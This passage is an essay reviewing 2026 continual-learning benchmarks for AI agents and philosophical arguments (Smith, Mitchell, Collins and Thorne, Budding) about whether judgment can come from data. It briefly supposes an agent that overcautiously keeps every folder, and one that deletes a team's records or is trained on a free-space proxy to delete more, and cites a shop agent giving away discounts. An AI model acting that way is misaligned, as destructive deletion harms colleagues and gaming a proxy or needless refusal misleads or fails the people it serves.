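A high score on a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything, since it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each agent twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the CL-Bench of Dou and colleagues.) They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved:

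gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. On this measure, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4 per cent across six kinds of work. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach beats dedicated memory systems. It produced the highest overall scores, but whether it also leads to more learning is less clear, because GPT-5.4 gained about 20 per cent both with its full history and with a memory system called Mem0.

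The six kinds of work allow a rough test of Kahneman and Klein's first condition. Sonnet learned quickly to predict sales, where the patterns were stable and useful. It learned almost nothing from a series of medical studies, where misleading correlations obscured the real causes. Experts had confirmed that the underlying pattern in those studies could be learned. But Sonnet also gained very little in a software project, which is about as regular as an environment can be, so regularity isn't enough. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback contradicted it.

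Better feedback clearly helps. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory product on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. With the product, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory if it learned only whether each attempt had been right, and 2.6 times as often if it also saw the correct actions after a failure. But it was repeating the same tasks, so a correction showed it exactly what to do next time. Even so, it solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, so storing an answer evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will find and follow it.

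Learning becomes harder when the world changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Methods that rewrite the model's instructions learned new tasks quickly, but one of them gained almost 40 points on financial questions and lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. Methods that train the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour forgot less but were slow to replace facts that had changed. Reinforcement learning was best at updating facts but performed poorly when rewards were unreliable. A model must also decide which old beliefs a new fact overturns, which the paper likens to the frame problem.

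The longest test so far is the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for which professionals wrote 120 tasks with five levels each. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, which builds on the earlier work. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness did best, but it passed only 47.7 per cent of all levels and completed 23.3 per cent of tasks, even though it could revise a failed submission once after detailed feedback. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, revising after feedback added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

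These scores partly reflect the test's design, because an agent must pass one level to reach the next. An agent with a steady 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46 per cent of all levels and finish about 24 per cent of the tasks, which almost exactly matches Opus 5's results. The totals fit a capable agent that didn't improve from one level to the next, but they would look the same if the agent improved while the levels got harder.

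Douglas's prediction for 2026 looks too optimistic on this evidence, at least for publicly tested systems. Those systems also had an easier task than the one Sutton has in mind. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes that a true continual learner should get no labels marking where one task ends and another begins, should never have its environment reset, and should learn throughout its working life. The tests of language models divide the work into separate tasks, and most reset the environment between attempts.

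### Outcomes that are slow, rare or disputed

All these experiments also had a clear way of scoring each attempt. Silver and Sutton write that the world offers many signals that could serve as rewards, such as costs, error rates, profits and exam results. Finding one that rewards good judgment is difficult, and the example of clearing the shared drive shows why.

Suppose an agent deletes the finance team's folder in April, and the team doesn't miss it until the following March. By then the agent has taken thousands of other actions, and somebody has to work out which one explains the missing records. The amount of free space on the drive can be measured immediately, but if developers use it as the reward, they will train the agent to delete more. A world model could help the agent foresee the team's complaint, but only if the model had already learned about such complaints from text or from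 another office.

Rare harm is difficult to learn from even when feedback is immediate. Suppose that checking a folder takes five minutes, that one in 200 unchecked deletions does harm, and that each harmful deletion sets work back by 2,000 minutes. Not checking then sets work back by ten minutes on average, twice the time a check takes. But an agent that makes 100 deletions without checking has a 61 per cent chance of doing no harm, and checks would then look like a waste of time. It would need about 600 unchecked deletions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one do harm.

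Unlike people, copies of an AI agent can pool their experience directly. If 10,000 copies each made one unchecked deletion, about 50 would do harm, and a developer could train every copy on those cases. Patel expects this pooling to make continual learning very powerful. It would teach agents to find out who uses an old folder before deleting it, but not that one finance team needs a particular folder every March, because that fact is rare in every other office too.

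An agent also sees only the results of what it did. If it keeps every folder it is unsure about, it never finds out which ones it could safely have deleted. A careless agent at least causes complaints, but an overcautious one may get no feedback that would correct it.

People may also disagree about whether the outcome was good. The manager got the tidy drive he or she wanted, but the finance team lost its records. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's satisfaction adjust the reward, but a manager who looks at the drive in April would be satisfied. Anthropic's shop agent had many satisfied customers while it was giving away discounts. In the HiL-Bench training, researchers could reward useful questions immediately only because they had planted the gaps themselves.

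Even an automatic check can penalise good work. In one of the database tasks that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, the model had to count two groups of loans. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone checked its query and found the right numbers, 16 and 154, but the grader rejected the answer because it listed the 16 first. The request hadn't specified an order. Training on this verdict might discourage a system from counting correctly or from checking its work.

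An employer could get faster feedback by asking the finance team in April to review a list of proposed deletions. Silver and Sutton want to leave this kind of prejudgement behind, because an agent trained on it can't learn anything the reviewers don't know. That is a serious limit for an agent meant to discover new materials, but it matters much less for one that only has to handle old files as carefully as a good colleague would.

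## Is there a part of judgment that data cannot supply?

Some critics think that better text, recordings and feedback still wouldn't give a system full judgment, because part of judgment can't come from data. The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought the missing part was a commitment to the world, while Collins thinks it is membership of a community.

Their arguments combine two kinds of claim. One is about performance, such as the claim that no system trained on data will ever clear shared drives as carefully as a good colleague would. Experiments could refute this. The other is about what counts as judgment. Suppose two agents behaved identically in every situation, and someone insisted that only one had judgment because only that one cared about the result. No experiment on the agents' behaviour could prove this wrong.

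### Reckoning and judgment

Smith set out his view in the book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and more briefly in the Scientific American essay *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He took the word "reckoning" from Thomas Hobbes, who held that reason is nothing but reckoning. A system reckons when it manipulates representations it receives as input. Smith thought that hand-written programs and neural networks both do this, and that neither will lead to human-level intelligence.

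He did think neural networks were a real advance. People divide the world into objects and properties, or "register" it, in ways that depend partly on their interests, culture and projects, rather than finding it already divided. A hand-written program is limited to its programmer's categories, while a neural network can keep details that those categories leave out. A network that classifies an x-ray as lung cancer can also retain the tumour's density and shape, which may affect the choice of drug.

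Smith thought judgment takes more than this. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it, but would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that there had been an earthquake. He might even have to replace the concepts he was using to describe the scene. A person with judgment holds both beliefs and concepts accountable to the world. Smith therefore thought that a world model isn't enough, because "no finite world model" can capture everything relevant, and somebody has to notice when the model stops fitting. He wrote that a child who had allowed a catastrophe might protest, "But I did everything you said!" and that this is why we leave children with adults.

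The point about finite models is true, but it also applies to people, since brains are finite too. On Smith's own account, people's advantage is that they can notice when their model has failed and repair it. Researchers can test whether an AI system does the same. For example, an agent might sort the files on a shared drive by the date of the last edit and treat a file from 2021 as old. If it then finds that a spreadsheet read this file an hour ago, it should not only relabel the file but also realise that edit dates are a poor guide to what people need.

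Results from games suggest that trained systems can do some of this. Claude Opus 4.7 kept its false theory about clicking after it had stopped working, but GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra also had to work out which groups of coloured cells to treat as objects. The games contain only a few kinds of things, so these results don't show that a system could rethink a category like "old" in an office. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that no trained system can correct its own concepts.

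Smith could answer that an agent only compares representations with other representations, because its tools' reports are just more input. But his coffee example also begins with a report, from his perceptual system. If people can use such reports to compare their representations with the world, he needs another difference between people and machines to explain why an agent can't.

### Does judgment need something at stake?

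Smith also argued that a system with judgment must be vulnerable to real threats and must care about what it is thinking about. He said it must "give a damn", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland.

Other writers have applied similar ideas to language models. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) uses Smith's argument to claim that ChatGPT has no personal perspective and no notion of truth, so it can't judge truth the way people do. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people's mistakes affect their relationships, livelihoods and identities, and describes a language model's judgment as "merely a linguistic prediction".

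Having a stake in the outcome could affect performance. Instructions and rewards cover only the harms that somebody thought of, whereas an employee who must face the finance team in March has a reason to look for others. If that is right, indifferent systems will keep missing harms that nobody listed.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, replies that Smith's ideal is too demanding to tell us where to use AI. People often fall short of it, as Smith admitted, so the choice should depend on how often people and machines make mistakes in a given job and how bad those mistakes are. A machine needn't be committed to our survival if its calculations are good enough at ensuring it. Pamuk adds that Smith never explained how to tell tasks that require judgment from those that require only reckoning.

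Having something to lose can also make judgment worse. A referee who has bet on the match has more at stake than one who hasn't, but we trust him less. Smith wanted judgment to be dispassionate, so the commitment he had in mind was presumably to getting things right. That makes it less clear why the system itself must be vulnerable. Shaikh's rule for asking questions takes into account the harm a mistake would do, and it works the same way if someone else suffers that harm.

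Having something at stake does matter for responsibility. A manager can reprimand an employee who loses the tax records, but nobody can hold an AI agent responsible in the same way. This is a good reason to keep a person accountable for the agent's work, though it isn't evidence that the agent makes bad decisions.

### Mitchell and "everything else"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for over 30 years, develops his view in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She recalls a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Mitchell thinks there will always be things AI systems haven't been trained on, however much data developers use, and that AI can't yet deal with them reliably.

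Mitchell argues that language models receive the world "on a silver platter", because the people who wrote their training text had already made sense of it. Models therefore lack the engagement with the world that lets people work out what to do in new situations. Mitchell equates this engagement with having a world model, whereas Smith thought that no world model would be enough. Her claim is easier to test than his, because a system that coped with new situations as well as people do would refute it.

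In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell adds that people actively seek information, while language models passively predict the next word. That describes the start of a model's training better than it describes what agents do. An agent can open a folder or try a key in an unfamiliar game, and Astra could not have won its games without exploring. But on the simulated iPhone tasks, many agents acted without checking settings that were available to them. Mitchell's claim that AI is unreliable in new situations therefore has good support, at least for office work, but her claim that it lacks a world model is harder to defend after Astra's results.

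Mitchell also gives her own view that chatbots have no self with anything at stake. Better performance wouldn't settle whether she is right.

### Learning by taking part

Collins argues that people acquire collective tacit knowledge only by taking part in a community. His April 2026 paper with Thorne in the philosophy journal *Synthese* applies this argument to physics.

Collins sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who claimed that the standard detectors couldn't work. One of them said the man "knows how to write a scientific paper", but they all chose to ignore the paper. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other, and the paper resembled older attacks on relativity that nobody took seriously any more. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such decisions largely by talking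 to each other in closed groups, which language models can't join.

Some of this knowledge is published later. Early builders of one type of laser often stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. A newcomer could copy this without anyone understanding why it helped. By the time the explanation was published, laser builders would have been discussing newer problems. Collins and Thorne therefore expect models that learn from text to remain behind practitioners, however much text they are trained on.

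But several of the physicists' reasons leave traces in writing, such as the author's publication record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from these traces, but they object that a statistical filter would also reject radical new ideas that turn out to be right. One physicist mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein". The physicists took the same risk, though, and the study didn't compare them with a model, so it can't show that they are better at recognizing which radical ideas are right.

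The paper also concedes that a model able to handle speech could perhaps be placed in an expert group and learn from its conversations, though it would first need something like an apprenticeship. Even Collins, after 45 years among these physicists, lacked their general training in physics. This makes the knowledge hard to acquire, but it could still be learned from data. Taking part in a group means hearing what people say, noticing whom they ignore and having them correct your mistakes, and a system could record or experience all of these.

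### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested language models on a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. The contestant should switch, because the first box has a one-third chance of containing the car and the remaining box has a two-thirds chance.

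In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still gave the standard answer, to switch doors, although the contestant could look through the glass to find the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or that developers had added the answer by hand. They don't think the models had become better at reasoning.

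They then wrote a version that nobody had discussed, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In late April 2025, they gave it to 20 models, and all of them recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. A contestant who does should keep the first box, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one. One person suggested switching to the open box, where the goat was already visible.

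The comparison is biased in favour of the people. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle and its solution to them, which probably made them look for a twist. The researchers also excluded four other people who replied, two of whom gave only a brief answer with no explanation and may never have thought about the value of a goat. The models' advice is also defensible, because the survivors "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", in which the car is the prize. Still, none of the 20 models mentioned the goat's milk, which a thoughtful adviser would have done.

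Collins and Thorne attribute this to what they call overshadowing, in which so much has been written about a famous problem that the model answers the famous version instead of the one in front of it. This is a better explanation than a lack of text, since people have written a great deal about food and fuel running out after a disaster. They cite two examples from Nikhil Anand. Asked about a dead cat put in a box with a nuclear isotope, GPT-4o gave it a 50 per cent chance of being alive. Asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that held them both, it proposed several unnecessary trips. Distance had a similar effect in the car wash problem. The remedy for both is probably practice on cases where the familiar answer is wrong.

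Collins and Thorne predict that models will handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because their paper will add the solution to the written record. Someone who thinks that models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same thing, so finding out who is right requires testing models on unpublished puzzles rather than this one.

Their broader claim is that language models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked". One of their own examples counts against it. When Collins made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled the change perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how. Astra's success on private games is stronger evidence against the claim, although Collins and Thorne expect machines to do well where the rules are fixed and social context doesn't matter. The everyday questions in CORE-100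 don't fall under that exception, and the best model did about as well on them as people did. But these questions test common sense that nearly everyone shares, and nobody has yet tested models in the same way on the unwritten habits of a closed group.

### Can a network have tacit knowledge?

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge from text. She uses a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it but an internal mechanism produces the behaviour the rule describes. Tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge, where a program stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up, and mere conformity, where a system's behaviour matches the rule regardless of what happens inside it.

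Suppose a network completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It may have memorised each sentence separately, or one mechanism may produce all the answers. A researcher can find out by altering the part of the network that produces one answer. The other answers will also change if they share a mechanism, but not if the network memorised each sentence.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

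- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that follow the same pattern of meaning go through the same internal mechanism.
- **Syntactic structure.** These inputs share a feature that sets the mechanism off.

He thought neural networks of this type fail the last condition, because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of an early language model, GPT-J, to change individual facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same.

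Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to reworded questions, or affected unrelated facts. Other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the facts may not be stored where they seemed to be. Her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, repeated this assessment in November 2025.

Davies's tacit knowledge also differs greatly from Polanyi's. Polanyi described a person who relies on clues while attending to something else and can't fully say what those clues are. Davies's definition requires neither awareness nor difficulty putting the knowledge into words. A model that readily tells you where the Eiffel Tower is can have tacit knowledge of that fact in Davies's sense, but in Polanyi's sense the knowledge is hardly tacit at all. Budding's argument therefore supports the view that training can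 produce general knowledge without anyone writing rules, but it doesn't show that models have learned what physicists know but never write down.

### Is good behaviour enough?

Functionalists hold that what a system does matters more than what it is made of. In their *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach and answer yes. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They want the same standard for machines. Their argument is about intelligence, but it extends naturally to judgment, so a system that acts sensibly across enough new cases would have judgment.

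In a functionalist test of judgment, those cases would have to let the system act and show what it notices. Chen and colleagues set a low bar for a world model, which a system passes if it can answer "what if" questions correctly. The models that recommended walking to the car wash could often do that when somebody asked the right question. The commentary also compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions. The comparison works less well for judgment, because much of judgment is noticing what nobody has asked about.

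The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous article, raises an older objection that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence. A large enough look-up table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent, even if it weren't too big to build. He adds that a quick look is enough to tell that fruit in a shop was grown, unless you know that people have been making convincing fakes.

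The general-agents theorem can't answer this question, because it concerns only an agent's choices, and a table could make the same ones. Davies's definition gives at least a partial answer, because a table has a separate entry for each case and so would fail its test of causal systematicity. Researchers can combine the two approaches by testing a system on new cases, then altering the system to see whether the same mechanism handles cases of the same kind. Maudlin's fruit example also supports using unpublished cases, since a model's training data may include the answers to published ones.

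### What each position predicts

Some of this dispute is about words. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith reserved "judgment" for an ideal that people often fail to meet. At the other extreme, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever regard ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires, according to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) describes his work as about the use and misuse of words rather than metaphysics. Employers don't have to wait for agreement. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) observes that people can measure a system's reliability without deciding whether it understands.

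The predictions below are partly inferences, since not all of these authors state them directly:

| Position | Expected behaviour | View that behaviour alone can't refute |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Systems go wrong when their concepts stop fitting the world | Without commitment, there is only reckoning |
| Mitchell | Systems remain unreliable in new situations unless they gain a world model | Chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake |
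| Collins and Thorne | Models fail on new kinds of questions until people write about them | The intelligence is in the people who wrote the text |
| Budding | A change to one internal mechanism affects all the answers that depend on it | Such a mechanism deserves the name of tacit knowledge |
| Chen and colleagues | Models can succeed on new cases as people do | Good behaviour is sufficient evidence of intelligence |

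One experiment could test the sociological argument. Researchers would give one copy of a model everything that a group of physicists had published, and another copy the same papers plus several years of the group's recorded meetings. Both copies and members of the group would then independently choose which of a set of new, unpublished papers deserved attention. If the recordings brought the second copy's choices closer to the physicists', the missing knowledge was in data that models hadn't been given. If the recordings made no difference, Collins would have better evidence that listening to a community can't replace belonging to it, although the model might also have failed to use the recordings.
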